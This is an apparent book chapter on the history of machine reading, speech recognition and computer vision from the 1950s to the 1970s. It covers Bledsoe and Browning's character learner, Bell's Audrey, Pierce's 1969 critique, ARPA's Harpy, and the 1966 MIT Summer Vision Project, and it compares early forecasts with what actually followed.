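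Customers could avoid much of this trouble by changing the print. Manufacturers designed fonts with simple shapes that a machine could easily tell apart. IBM's 1418 reader, promised for early 1962, read the typeface of one of IBM's own office machines.

The National Bureau of Standards judged that reading machines were limited in practice mainly by the quality of the print, then by the number of different characters and the handling of the paper, and far less by the method of recognition. The founder of Intelligent Machines Research agreed, and warned that even the most sophisticated logic would fail on very poor print. A company that printed its own forms could improve the print, but the translation projects wanted to read books and journals that had already been printed.

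Many customers asked for no more than one error in 100,000 characters, although typists commonly made one in 500. A machine can get close to that limit by rejecting any character it cannot match clearly and leaving it to a person. The Bureau calculated that typing and checking 100,000 words cost about $2,500. A machine that read them at a tenth of a cent a word and rejected 40% of them would cost $100, plus $1,000 for typing the rejected words. Even with that many rejections, the machine would save more than half the money.

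A Navy office tested a Farrington reader on forms its staff had typed in the field with a slightly modified typeface. After people had removed the badly prepared forms, the machine accepted at least 80% of the rest. In the preliminary results, it got 0.33% of characters wrong, compared with 0.2% for a typist, and made errors on about 3% of the forms. These results were good enough for stock control, but they came from one typeface and from typists who had been told how to prepare the forms.

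### Magnetic ink

In 1956 the American Bankers Association recommended printing account numbers on cheques in magnetic ink. The bankers preferred this to optical reading mainly because a magnetic reader does not detect ordinary ink, so it can read a number under a teller's stamp or a customer's scribble.

A French system from Compagnie des Machines Bull shows how far designers could simplify the task. Each digit consisted of seven vertical lines separated by gaps of either 0.2 or 0.4 millimetres. The machine identified the digit from the order of wide and narrow gaps. Six gaps of two widths allow 64 patterns, more than the ten digits and few symbols a bank needs. The designers arranged the lines so that people could also recognise the digits.

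Retailers wanted optical reading because shops could keep their cash registers and plastic charge plates and change only the typeface. The success of magnetic cheques is weak evidence about machine reading in general, since the banks controlled the ink, the font and the position of the number on the cheque. That success still encouraged the wider industry. Munson (1968) described how, after the banks adopted their font, makers of optical readers moved from single special fonts to several ordinary ones, and from clean copy to typewriter ribbon and even carbon copies.

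### Learning letters from examples

Some researchers wanted a program that would not need a special font. In *Pattern Recognition and Reading by Machine*, Bledsoe and Browning (1959) described one that learned each character from examples. They projected a character onto a grid of 150 photocells and recorded each cell as dark (1) or light (0). They then grouped the cells at random into 75 pairs, each with four possible states (00, 01, 10 or 11).

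To teach the program the letter I, they showed it an I. For each of the 75 pairs, the program marked in a table that an I had produced that pair's state. More examples, in other shapes and positions, added more marks. To read an unknown character, the program found the character's 75 states and counted how many were already marked for each of 36 letters and digits. It chose the letter or digit with the highest count, out of a possible 75.

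The method relies on a letter's shape ruling out some states. If two cells are far apart in the same row, a narrow upright I can darken either one as it moves sideways, but never both, so the state 11 stays unmarked for I. The top bar of a T can darken both. A program that looked at single cells instead would soon record every cell as sometimes dark and sometimes light for both letters, so it could not tell them apart.

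Larger groups of cells hold more information but need more memory. With groups of *n* cells, the table needs

2ⁿ × (150 / n) × 36 bits.

Pairs need 10,800 bits and groups of five need 34,560. A single group of all 150 cells would need 36 × 2¹⁵⁰ bits, far more than any computer could hold, and would recognise only exact copies of images it had been shown.

When the program learned one hand-printed alphabet at a time, it did about equally well with single cells (56% correct) and pairs (54%). When it learned five alphabets together, pairs improved to 68% and single cells fell to 46%. Bledsoe and Browning raised their best score on hand printing to 96% by also trying each character in several positions. Handwritten script letters were harder, even when presented separately. The program got 50% of them right using groups of five cells and eleven alphabets.

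They then added context by giving the program a list of 677 common short words. For an unknown word, it added up the letter scores for each listed word of the same length and chose the word with the highest total. It recognised "the" in this way after misreading it letter by letter, with a total of 146 against 144 for another word. Context raised accuracy on script from about 59% to 94%.

The script percentages appear to come from samples of only about 90 to 110 characters, since 94.32%, for example, is 83 out of 88. The word list was also short, and Bledsoe and Browning expected a longer one to lower the score. Using context could also produce errors that read smoothly, the kind that worried Bar-Hillel in translation. In one test the program was given "The computation is done by the usual machine", and the version that used pairs returned "it" for "is" and "great" for "usual". A reader might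 notice the first mistake but would have no reason to suspect the second.

Bledsoe and Browning had shown that their program could learn separate characters, and they wrote that such a program would be useful "at once" for general reading machines. But a reading machine also has to find the characters on the page.

Oliver Selfridge proposed another design, Pandemonium, in 1958. It divided recognition among many small programs, which he called demons. Some looked for features such as a horizontal bar, others combined the evidence for each letter, and a final one chose the letter with the most support. Campaigne, in *Time Is* (1964), compared the arrangement to a situation room, where every demon can use and update the information on one big board. He considered the programming of such systems almost unexplored.

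Researchers also disagreed about where the features should come from. Bledsoe and Browning picked their pairs at random and kept them. Uhr and Vossler's *A Pattern Recognition Program that Generates, Evaluates, and Adjusts its Own Operators* described a program that could start with no features. It made up its own, gave more weight to those that helped it identify characters, and replaced those that did not. By 1961 Uhr and Vossler had tried it on outline drawings of shoes, chairs and cartoon faces as well as letters.

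### Dated forecasts

The table compares forecasts from 1957 to 1961 with what followed. Most of them come from the survey by the National Bureau of Standards.

| Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | The Bureau's first survey: good prospects for small sets of clean characters, but considerable work before machines could read full pages or average typing | Correct |
| August 1957 | Reifler: a device that takes in a whole page at a glance in about two years | In 1959 the best estimates put a reliable reader five more years away |
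| April 1959 | O. N. Minot: "much more complicated tasks" of visual recognition within two to five years | Too vague to score |
| 1959 | Estimates that Bar-Hillel accepted: a reliable and versatile print reader in five years | The Air Force's translation centre still typed its Russian text in 1964 |
| By 1961 | H. L. Philipson: the obsolescence of the punched card "is at hand" | Offices went on using punched cards through the 1970s |

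The careful forecast of 1957 was the most accurate because it separated the easy form of the task from the hard one. The Bureau's staff had inspected the machines and had none to sell. Philipson was president of a company that was developing reading machines, and Reifler ran a translation project that needed one. Five forecasts are too few to prove that a stake in the outcome caused the errors, but the pattern is what one would expect if it did.

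In 1961 the Bureau found "rather less progress" than it might have expected, given how many organisations could use a reader. It still thought at least half a dozen suppliers might build a machine for several hundred different characters in 12 to 18 months, with the prototype costing up to $350,000. This forecast was for a custom machine that would read a known set of characters, not one that could read any book.

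Forecasters gave different reasons for the delay. Minot thought that reading many typefaces, handwriting and diagrams mostly awaited "the necessary economic push". Money did matter, since a reader that could handle one font cost as much as a computer. But if money had been the main obstacle, handwriting should have followed soon after print. The American, Canadian, Dutch and German post offices were all paying for research on address readers, and reading handwriting would have been worth a great deal to them.

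Popular accounts often described work in progress as finished products. Halacy wrote in 1962 that the post office used letter readers that scanned addresses and sorted mail faster than the eye could follow. A year earlier, Philco was still developing an address reader for the US Post Office, designed to sort mail to as many as 50 addresses.

### Broken letters, crowded pages and handwriting

Template matching and Bledsoe and Browning's program both assume that the input is one whole character. Real print often doesn't meet this condition, because heavy ink joins neighbouring letters, so that "rn" looks like "m", and faint ink splits a letter into pieces. This was still a problem in 1997, when *Comparison of Human and Machine Word Recognition* described dividing poor documents into characters as just as big a problem as recognising the characters.

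Context can sometimes settle which letter is meant. If a machine reads the beginning of a word as "acoui", it can change the "o" to "q", because no English word starts with "acoui". The Bureau gave this example in 1961 of what it hoped machines would eventually do. This correction requires some knowledge of English, which a machine for recognising shapes was not supposed to need.

Page layout caused further trouble. A scientific article has columns, footnotes, equations, subscripts and diagrams, and a reader has to decide which marks are text and in what order to read them. The Bureau suggested that people could sort the pages by font and cover the diagrams and small footnotes before the machine saw them. This would have worked, but people would still have had to do some of the work that the machine was meant to save.

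Even people could not always find the "one right answer" when characters were printed by hand. In *A Note on Human Recognition of Hand-Printed Characters*, Neisser and Weene (1960) asked nine people to identify isolated hand-printed characters. Individuals got between 94.9% and 96.5% right, and taking the group's best guess for each character raised this only to 96.8%. Pooling answers removes most careless mistakes, so the remaining errors probably occurred because some characters did not contain enough information to identify them.

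At 96% accuracy per character, a person reading each letter separately would get a five-letter word right about 82% of the time. People read printed notes much better than that because they use the rest of the word and the sentence. A machine that recognised isolated characters as well as a person would therefore still read handwriting poorly, and better shape recognition could not fully make up for the missing context. Customers who demanded one error in 100,000 characters were asking for accuracy that people could not achieve with this material.

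Machines were much further behind than this comparison suggests. General statistical methods had misread 42% to 60% of the characters in a well-known hand-printed collection. In *Experiments with Highleyman's Data*, Munson, Duda and Hart (1968) reduced the error on the same characters to 32% by first detecting the edges of the strokes. They also estimated the lowest error rate that people could achieve and proposed it as the standard for machines, because the images were too coarse for anyone to expect perfection.

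The same group, at the Stanford Research Institute, then collected better images. After training on the printing of 32 people, its system correctly identified 85% of 2,346 characters printed by 17 others. When it was trained and tested on one person's printing, it got 97% right. A forecaster who saw only a single-writer demonstration could therefore think the general problem was nearly solved. Commercial machines of the time relied on trained writers. IBM's 1287 could read hand-printed digits and five letters, but only if people printed them with great care, in effect following a special font.

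Researchers' memories of this work can be misleading. In the 2011 recording *Handwriting recognition machines at the MIT labs*, Minsky recalled that hand-printed text "wasn't so hard" and that joined handwriting was harder. He was right about the order, but the results from 1968 show that hand printing was also hard when the writers were strangers. He added that if a machine recorded the pen's movement, changes in speed made it fairly easy to tell an M from an N. This method requires people to write on a special device, so it cannot help a machine read posted mail. Minsky thought machines still could not read handwriting very well, although neural networks had by then been reading many cheques and postcodes for years.

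### Reading ordinary type aloud

In 1947 Wiener expected machines that read print to the blind to arrive before machine translation. Inventors had been working on such machines since long before computers. The Optophone, which Fournier d'Albe demonstrated in 1912, turned the shapes of letters into patterns of sound. It did not identify the letters, so its users had to learn the code. A machine that identified the letters itself would be far easier to use, but participants at a 1958 technical meeting on reading machines for the blind still expected such machines to be so large and expensive that they would belong in libraries. In 1961 a commercial character reader cost $120,000 to $200,000 or more and took up as much space as a small computer.

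In 1976 Raymond Kurzweil introduced a machine that scanned a printed page, recognised ordinary type in many fonts (omnifont reading) and read the text aloud in a synthetic voice. Blind people could use it without a sighted helper. Kurzweil (1991) wrote in *Machine Intelligence* that reading machines had served blind and dyslexic people since the 1970s. His account is evidence that people used the machines, but it doesn't establish how many errors the early ones made. They could have been useful despite errors, because a listener can often correct a misread letter from the rest of the sentence.

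If Kurzweil's machine counts as the "reliable and versatile" reader of the 1959 estimates, it took 17 years instead of five. Even that comparison is generous to the forecasters, because they wanted a machine to feed Russian text to a computer, and a translation program needed cleaner text than a listener did. Wiener's forecast, which gave no date, was more accurate. By 1976 a machine could read ordinary print to a blind person, but fully automatic high-quality translation (FAHQT) was not yet possible.

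## The speech typewriter: early demonstrations, Pierce's attack and the ARPA programme, 1952 to 1976

The first speech recognisers, like the first reading machines, worked because their builders limited what the machines had to recognise. In *Automatic Recognition of Spoken Digits* (1952), Davis, Biddulph and Balashek, three engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories, described a machine that recognised ten words, the digits from "oh" to "nine". They reported that it got 97% to 99% of digits right at telephone sound quality for a single speaker, after they had adjusted the circuits to that person's voice.

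The machine became known as Audrey, short for automatic digit recogniser. It relied on the resonant frequencies of the throat and mouth, called formants, which shift as the tongue and lips move. Audrey split the sound into a low band and a high band and counted how often the wave crossed zero in each, which gave a rough value for the strongest frequency in that band. As someone says a digit, these two frequencies trace a characteristic path. Audrey compared the path with ten stored ones and, in about a fifth of a second, lit a lamp for the closest match, or no lamp if nothing matched well.

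The stored patterns came from the voice of K. H. Davis, one of the designers. David (1957), in *Voice-Actuated Machines*, gave the accuracy as 93% for Davis himself and 70% to 80% for other men, and wrote that Audrey did not respond well to women or children. Lindgren (1965), in *Machine recognition of human language*, gave 50% to 60% for speakers the machine had not been adjusted for. The figures differ, but they all show a steep drop, which matters more for a whole telephone number than for one digit. If errors are independent, 97% accuracy per digit means about 81% of seven-digit numbers are recognised correctly, and 75% accuracy means only 13% are.

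*Time* described Audrey as "an electronic telephone girl". Scientific American's *Ears for Computers* (1955) understated the difficulty with voices other than a designer's, calling it "a little trouble".

### A typewriter with ten words

In 1956 Harry Olson and Herbert Belar of the electronics company RCA described a machine that typed the syllables it recognised. It divided each syllable into 40 cells, with eight frequency bands and five time slices of 0.04 seconds. A relay closed in every cell where the sound was strong enough, so each syllable produced a pattern much like a letter on an optical reader's grid. The word "I" closed 15 relays. To add a syllable, the engineers repeated it many times, noted which relays closed every time, and wired those relays to the right typewriter keys.

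One version recognized the words "are", "see", "a", "I", "can", "you", "read", "it", "so" and "sir", which a speaker could arrange into many short sentences. In *Automatic Speech Recognition*, Fry (1961) reported 98% accuracy for one speaker, who had to pronounce each word carefully.

Olson described a later version with 200 syllables in the IEEE History Center's *Oral-History:Harry F. Olson* (1975). He thought 200 would do "pretty well" for English, although he put the number of English syllables at about 2,000. Each user first had to record every syllable perhaps ten times, or 2,000 recordings in all. When the machine used another person's recordings, it was right about 75% of the time if the two voices were similar and as little as 25% if they were very different. The user had to speak slowly. The machine spelled words as they sounded, and Olson expected a secretary to retype the result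 with proper spelling, so a person would still do part of the work, as in the translation centres.

The builders of these machines made fairly modest predictions and gave no dates. David, who ran acoustics research at Bell, wrote that the popular idea of a voice typewriter would be difficult to achieve because the rules for turning sounds into English spelling are so complicated. He thought it was reasonable to expect a machine that typed English by sound in the foreseeable future, and that people could learn to read its output with a little training. Olson and Belar expected a phonetic typewriter to be a personal instrument for one user, and wrote that the analysis of speech still needed considerable work.

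Bell also had a use for speech recognition in telephone transmission. English has about 40 phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another, and people speak about ten of them a second. Encoding each phoneme takes a little over five binary digits, so a machine that recognised phonemes could send speech at about 50 digits a second, and a machine at the other end would rebuild the voice. David thought the full saving was probably out of reach, but even part of it would let one cable carry many more calls.

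### Why ordinary speech is harder

The methods used in the demonstrations were hard to extend from ten words to a useful vocabulary. Fry argued that nobody could even double either machine's vocabulary with the same method and get anything like the same accuracy. Each new word adds a pattern that the machine might confuse with the existing ones. David gave the example that a machine could easily tell "open" from "shut" but would have much more trouble telling "shut" from "shoot".

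Phonemes seemed to offer a way round this problem, since a machine that recognised all 40 could in principle spell out any word. According to Lindgren, researchers from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s believed that speech recognition would quickly follow once they could break speech into its basic parts, and that larger vocabularies would then need only larger machines. This was in effect a forecast, and it failed because phonemes in natural speech are not separate pieces of sound.

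The most obvious difficulty is that speakers don't pause between words. "Grey tape" and "great ape" contain nearly the same sounds, and a listener often has to identify the words before knowing where one ends and the next begins.

Neighbouring sounds also change one another. The tongue and lips are still moving towards the position for one phoneme when the brain tells them to start on the next, so they hardly ever reach it. The frequencies at the start of "dee" move differently from those at the start of "doo", although both words begin with the same consonant. A stored pattern for "d" taken from one word may therefore not match the "d" in another.

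Speakers also pronounce the same vowel differently. Lindgren printed measurements from 33 men and 28 women who repeated the same vowels. For the vowel in "feet", the lowest formant ranged from 190 to 406 cycles a second and the next from 2,000 to 3,100. For the vowel in "fit", the ranges were 206 to 534 and 1,710 to 2,700. A vowel with formants at 300 and 2,300 could be either, depending on who said it. People seem to tell them apart by judging a vowel against the speaker's other vowels, which a machine with fixed patterns cannot do.

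Some words, such as "to", "too" and "two", sound the same, so a speech typewriter has to use the rest of the sentence to choose between them. People rely on context far more than they notice. Fry wrote that a listener can follow continuous English after correctly recognising only half of the phonemes, by using knowledge of the language to fill in the others.

Fry and Peter Denes had built a machine at University College London to find out whether such knowledge would help. It recognised four vowels and nine consonants, and stored the probability that each of these sounds would follow each of the others. Suppose the sound alone gives "k" a score of 0.5 and "t" a score of 0.4, but "t" is three times as likely as "k" to follow the previous sound. The machine multiplies each score by the matching probability and types "t". With the same speech and acoustic equipment, adding these probabilities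 raised the share of words it got right from 24% to 44%.

A score of 44% on a small list of words from one speaker was useless for dictation, but the experiment isolated a cause of the low score. Fry concluded that each test should give every phoneme a probability instead of making a yes-or-no decision about individual sounds. The machine should then combine these probabilities with the frequencies of short sequences of phonemes and words. He proposed statistics as a source of knowledge about language at almost the same time as Bar-Hillel dismissed them for translation. Hidden Markov models, the statistical method behind later commercial dictation, applied much the same idea on a far larger scale.

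### Lindgren's survey of 1965

By 1965 most researchers agreed with Fry that a recogniser needed knowledge of the language, but few knew how to supply it. Lindgren, a staff writer for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, wrote that recognising natural speech seemed "still far away". No machine could deal with continuous speech, and he thought one was unlikely to appear before the end of the decade.

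He based this judgement on the difference between results for isolated words and for connected speech. John Hemdal and George Hughes, for example, had written a program that identified ten vowels from the positions of their formants. It got 92% right in words spoken separately, while human listeners got 88% to 96% right on the same recordings. Its accuracy on connected speech was poor.

The researchers Lindgren spoke to were discouraged. The goal that had seemed "around the corner" a few years earlier now looked further off, and some engineers had moved to other work. One researcher told him that the field needed a good idea. Leon Harmon of Bell, who worked on handwriting, wondered whether to have machines do less of the work and people more, much as Bar-Hillel had recommended for translation. At RCA, however, the builders of a new consonant recogniser, which they had tested on six speakers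 saying single syllables, believed that all its principles would extend directly to continuous speech.

Lindgren's forecast held up well. When the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) planned its speech programme in 1971, researchers had almost no experience of systems for connected speech. He also correctly identified the use of grammar, meaning and general knowledge as the larger part of the problem. He was less certain how to solve it, and suggested that it might require a deep study of the brain and nervous system.

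### Pierce's letter

In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, who had chaired the ALPAC committee on translation, attacked speech recognition in "Whither Speech Recognition?", a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. Furui (2015), in an article with the same title, summarises the letter's main argument. Pierce thought that general speech recognition was not in prospect for some time and that special-purpose machines could do very little. He argued that people take in only a small part of what someone says from the sound and fill in the rest from memory. On a noisy train, for example, a native speaker of English can follow a conversation that a foreigner with fluent English cannot, although both hear the same sound. Pierce concluded that a general speech typewriter was impossible unless it had intelligence and knowledge of the language comparable to a native speaker's.

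The train example is good evidence that knowledge helps, but it doesn't establish how much of a native speaker's knowledge dictation needs. The London machine had nearly doubled its score using only the frequencies of pairs of sounds. If other small pieces of knowledge helped as much, a machine might take dictation usefully long before it had a native speaker's knowledge. Pierce's claim is also hard to assess, because he gave no test for "comparable" knowledge. It resembles Bar-Hillel's argument about the box in the pen but is more cautious, because Pierce stated a condition without claiming that no machine could ever meet it.

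Pierce criticised the field's methods more harshly. He compared many of its researchers to "mad inventors" and "untrustworthy engineers" who attracted money with glamour and deceit. He wrote that after all the time and funding, their work had given them experience but did not amount to experiment, and they had gained no basic, clear and certain knowledge.

Pierce had a point about some of the work, but his accusation was too broad. A builder who adjusts a machine by trial and error until it recognises ten words may learn little about why it works. Two researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had admitted in 1959 that anyone designing a vowel recogniser still had to find much of the necessary information that way. But Fry and Denes had run an experiment in which they changed one thing, kept the rest the same and measured the difference.

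Pierce also saw no economic use for the speech recognition that already worked. He estimated that machines could recognise about 95% of words when the vocabulary was small and the speakers few, but thought keyboards and punched cards did well enough. One example of the state of the art was the Stanford program that Vicens described in *Aspects of Speech Recognition by Computer* (1969), which took two to three seconds a word to recognise a list of 54 words from one speaker whose voice it had been trained on. Six years later, Olson was still unsure whether an RCA machine that let postal workers read out zip codes was better than a keyboard.

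Researchers in artificial intelligence agreed with Pierce about how much speakers leave out, and admitted that the results of experiments were often obscure. But they thought it was still unclear how much speech a machine could transcribe from sound and grammar alone. Even a rough phonetic transcript might be useful, as David had suggested. Their best answer was that a person giving instructions to a computer can sensibly say only a limited number of things. A program can know what these are, and so have the relevant knowledge without knowing everything that a native speaker knows. As for the keyboard, most people talk four to ten times as fast as they type.

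The defenders agreed that 95% accuracy on about 100 words was not good enough. But they thought speech recognition might become economically useful for limited jobs, such as controlling a shared computer, with computers ten times as fast, a screen that displayed what the machine had recognised, and a few more years of work on the programs.

Furui writes that Pierce's judgement stopped speech recognition research at Bell Laboratories, and that the work resumed some years later with Fumitada Itakura, a visiting researcher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. But Bell had already pulled back before Pierce's letter. In 1965 James Flanagan, one of its leading speech researchers, told Lindgren that his group was not working on a recogniser. By 1975 Bell was publishing on recognition again. *A Speaker-Independent Digit-Recognition System* (1975) described a machine that recognised digits without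 being trained for each new user. The need for such training had been Audrey's main weakness at its debut 23 years earlier, and the paper noted that many other recognisers still performed much worse without it.

### A target in writing

ARPA disagreed with Pierce and in 1971 began a five-year programme called Speech Understanding Research. A study group led by Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University had already specified what a successful system would have to do. Few forecasts of the period defined their targets so completely.

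The word "understanding" referred to both the method and the goal. *A Framework For Speech Understanding*, which describes work at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), uses the term for systems that draw on knowledge of the language, unlike recognisers that use only sound. The study group therefore counted errors of meaning. A machine that recognised "the papers by Smith" as "a paper by Smith" would have got words wrong but might still carry out the right search.

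The table compares the group's main requirements with the results of Harpy, the most successful of the systems.

| Requirement | Target set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of speech | Connected sentences | Connected sentences |
| Speakers | Many, with slight adjustment to each | Three men and two women, each after 20 or so practice sentences |
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
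| Language | Artificial grammar, limited task | Requests to search a collection of documents |
| Errors of meaning | Below 10% | 5% |
| Computing per second of speech | About 300 million instructions | About 28 million instructions |
| Time allowed | Five years | Met |

On a computer that carried out a million instructions a second, the target would have permitted five minutes of processing for each second of speech. Harpy would have needed 28 seconds. That was still far too slow for conversation, but the study group had allowed for faster computers. The weakest result was the number of speakers, since the target was "many" and Harpy had only five.

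### How Harpy searched

Bruce Lowerre built Harpy at Carnegie Mellon after comparing two earlier systems there, Hearsay-I and Dragon. Hearsay-I stored its knowledge as separate procedures, while Dragon used a network with a probability for each step from one state to the next (*The Harpy speech recognition system*, 1976). Harpy kept the network but left out the probabilities.

Before Harpy could recognise anything, a program combined the grammar, the pronunciations of the words and the ways sounds change where words meet into a single network of about 15,000 states. Each state stood for a sound and was linked to every sound that could come next, so each complete path through the network was one way of pronouncing one permitted sentence.

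1. It divided the recording into short stretches and compared each with a set of stored sound patterns.
2. It started at the beginning of the network and followed every permitted link, giving each path a score for how well its sounds matched the recording so far.
3. After each stretch it dropped the paths that scored much worse than the best one, and extended the rest.
4. At the end it took the path with the best total and read off the words along it.

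The third step, now known as beam search, made the method practical. Harpy followed several candidates at once, because following every path would have taken too long and following only the best one risked losing the right sentence when a cough or a slurred consonant briefly lowered its score. Later sounds could then correct an early mistake, but Harpy could still lose the right sentence for good if its score fell too low at any point.

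This design dealt with each of the difficulties that had defeated simple pattern matching. Harpy identified the word boundaries as it chose the best path through the network, so it did not have to find them first. The network already included the ways neighbouring sounds change one another, and Harpy used the practice sentences to adjust its sound patterns to each speaker. The grammar supplied the context. But Harpy could only choose sentences that were in the network. If a user said anything else, at best it could find the permitted sentence that sounded most similar, and the result would look sensible.

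### Did the grammar make the target easy?

ARPA funded several competing systems. Carnegie Mellon also built Hearsay-II, in which separate modules for sounds, syllables, words and phrases posted guesses on a shared "blackboard". Campaigne had compared Pandemonium to a similar big board. Erman and Lesser (1978) record that Hearsay-II was successfully demonstrated when the programme ended in September 1976. The company Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN) built HWIM ("Hear What I Mean") to answer questions about travel budgets. The System Development Corporation (SDC), which had worked with SRI, built a system to answer questions about ships.

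The systems' grammars differed greatly in how much they allowed. A common measure of this is the branching factor, the average number of words the grammar allows at each point in a sentence.

| System | Branching factor | Sentences understood |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 33 | 95% |
| Hearsay-II, narrower grammar | 33 | 91% |
| Hearsay-II, wider grammar | 46 | 74% |
| SDC | 105 | 24% |
| HWIM | Nearly 200 | 44% |

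Harpy had a vocabulary of 1,011 words, but at a typical point in a sentence it had to choose among only about 33. Critics could fairly say that "1,000 words" made the achievement sound larger than it was. A five-word sequence has about 39 million possibilities with 33 choices for each word, 320 billion with 200 choices, and about 10¹⁵ with the whole vocabulary.

The results for Hearsay-II support them, because the same system did much worse when its grammar was only moderately wider. But these were small tests, and differences in grammar can't explain all the results. HWIM faced almost twice as many choices as the SDC system and still understood more sentences. The branching factor also doesn't account for how similar the words sound, so 33 words like "shut" and "shoot" could be harder to tell apart than 100 that sound very different.

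Harpy's builders could reply that they had done what the study group asked. The 1971 target explicitly allowed an artificial grammar and a limited task, and by its terms the forecast was correct and on time. The target was flawed because it fixed the size of the vocabulary but set no minimum branching factor, which is the number of those words a user could say next.

ARPA did not fund the further programme the researchers wanted, and did not resume large-scale support for speech recognition until the mid-1980s. A user of Harpy had to know which sentences its grammar allowed. That might be acceptable for someone who searched a collection of documents every day, but nobody could dictate an ordinary letter that way.

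## Scene understanding: the 1966 summer project and the vision work around it, 1963 to 1976

Vision researchers also began with a narrow range of pictures. Rosenfeld's *From Image Analysis to Computer Vision* (1998) lists the first kinds analysed by computer as text, microscope photographs, nuclear particle tracks and aerial photographs. Programs could treat most of these as flat patterns. A picture of a room is harder because the program has to work out a three-dimensional arrangement from a flat image, and many arrangements can produce the same image.

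### Roberts's blocks

Lawrence Roberts, a doctoral student at MIT, took on this problem for plain solid blocks in *Machine perception of three-dimensional solids* (1963). He could not use the template matching that worked for printed digits, because a block's outline changes with the viewing angle. Instead, he stored three-dimensional models of a few simple solids, such as a cube and a wedge. His system first turned a photograph into a line drawing and then interpreted the drawing.

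1. The first program looked for places where the brightness changed sharply and joined them into straight lines.
2. The second program looked for groups of lines that one of the models could produce if it were turned, moved or stretched.
3. If an object had a more complicated shape, the program built it up from several models.
4. It used the geometry of the camera to calculate where each object stood.

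The last step needs an extra assumption. A block twice as large and twice as far away gives the same image, so a single photograph is not enough to determine the distance. Roberts assumed that every object rested on the ground or on another object. Given the positions of the camera and the ground, the program can calculate a block's distance from the point where it meets the ground, and then calculate its size from that distance.

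The system could locate every object in a scene, including objects that partly hid one another, but only if the objects were flat-sided, the models could describe them, and the photograph was clear enough to give a usable line drawing. Neither program could have handled a curved object such as a teapot.

### The plan of July 1966

MIT's artificial intelligence group, led by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, wanted a computer with a camera and a mechanical arm to deal with real objects. In 1965 and 1966 it had programs that built towers from blocks they could see, as long as the blocks were well lit and did not hide one another. On 7 July 1966 the group set out a larger plan. Papert (1966), in *The Summer Vision Project*, gave it three goals:

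- **Figure and ground:** divide a picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos".
- **Region description:** describe the shape and surface of each region. Papert thought this was inseparable in practice from the first goal.
- **Object identification:** name the objects by matching them with a vocabulary of known ones.

The plan also specified which objects the program should handle, and when.

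| Stage | Objects | Surfaces and background |
|---|---|---|
| July | Balls, bricks and cylinders that do not overlap | Each face has one colour or texture, and the background is even |
| August, first priority | The same shapes, for example a cigarette pack or a battery | Writing, coloured bands and complex backgrounds |
| August, afterwards | Tools, cups and similar objects | Not specified |

Papert thought the plan was original in starting from surfaces instead of lines. The camera would measure the light at each point through colour filters, and the program would group neighbouring points with similar properties into regions. It would then trace each region's boundary, divide it into straight and curved pieces, and compare the result with stored descriptions. A cylinder, for example, has two visible faces. One is smooth and convex. The other has four sides, which are, in order, a straight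 line, a convex curve, another straight line and a concave curve, with opposite sides parallel.

The memo divided this work among eleven people. Gerald Sussman coordinated the meetings and shared responsibility for several parts, including the first division into regions and the final identification of objects. Leslie Lamport, later well known for his work on distributed computing, was responsible for the program's record of which parts of the picture it had examined. *Summer Vision Programs*, another memo, apparently describes what he wrote that summer. In a note on it, Lamport recalls programming for the project but not the memo, which he considers of no technical interest.

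### The legend

In the popular story, Minsky told an undergraduate to connect a camera to a computer over the summer and get the computer to describe what it saw. In another version, the MIT group gave object recognition to several undergraduates because it seemed simple. When a colleague repeated that second version on a university mailing list, Turk (2016), in *50 years of computer vision*, replied that it was folklore and only partly true. He had heard Minsky tell a class that the group was not so naive. By that account, the memo described one early project, and the group put Sussman, then an undergraduate, in charge to bring in a fresh perspective.

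Minsky had an obvious reason to prefer this account, but the memo supports most of it. Papert wrote of building "a significant part of a visual system" and gave a short list of objects. Still, the memo could easily have encouraged the legend, because Papert opened it by calling the project an attempt to make good use of summer workers, directed anyone interested to Sussman, and listed naming objects as the final goal.

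Even with Turk's correction, the plan was ambitious. The July target was close to what the group had already done with well-lit, separate blocks. The August targets were much harder. To name a cup against a complex background, a program has to ignore printed patterns, handle curved surfaces and recognise cups of different shapes. Papert allowed less than two months for all this.

Seven years later, the group's vision system still could not handle the balls and cylinders of the July target. Minsky and Papert (1973) wrote in *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973* that it could deal only with flat-sided objects whose faces were uniform. A group at Stanford University had begun work on cones, cylinders and spheres but had not taken it far enough to learn whether existing methods would be adequate.

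The summer workers may still have got a program to pick out a ball on a plain background. The memo set no success rate or number of pictures to analyse, so success on one picture might have been enough. It treated everyday objects as a few weeks' work beyond plain ones, which was wrong by many years, but it did not promise to solve vision in a summer.

### How SEE separated objects

Adolfo Guzman-Arenas, one of the people assigned to object identification, soon produced the group's most impressive result, a program called SEE. It took a line drawing of flat-sided objects and worked out which regions belonged to the same object. Unlike Roberts's program, it did not need models of the objects. SEE relied mainly on the corners where lines meet, because their shapes are evidence of which faces belong together (Guzman-Arenas, 1968, *Computer Recognition of Three-Dimensional Objects in a Visual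 Scene*).

Suppose the drawing shows a single cube with its top, left and right faces visible.

1. Three lines meet at the middle corner in the shape of a Y, which Guzman-Arenas called a fork. SEE links each pair of faces around it: top with left, left with right, and right with top.
2. Each of the three inner edges runs from this corner to the outline, where it meets two outer edges in the shape of an arrow. SEE links the faces on either side of the arrow's shaft, so each pair of faces now has a second link.
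3. The other three corners on the outline have only two lines and add no links in this example.
4. SEE merges regions that share two strong links. The three faces therefore become one object.

Suppose a second cube stands partly behind the first. Where the outline of the front cube cuts off an edge of the back one, the lines form a T. A T usually means that one object hides another, so SEE treats it as evidence against linking the regions on opposite sides of the bar. SEE links the faces of each cube to one another but not to those of the other cube, and reports two objects. If an edge disappears behind the front object and reappears on the other side, SEE can match the two Ts and link the separated parts.

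Two blocks sometimes line up so that their corners coincide in the picture and form a misleading fork or arrow. SEE handled many such accidents correctly because one false link was usually not enough to merge two objects. It also used weaker links, such as those from parallel lines, and had a special rule for a single region with only one link. With these rules it correctly separated complicated piles of blocks.

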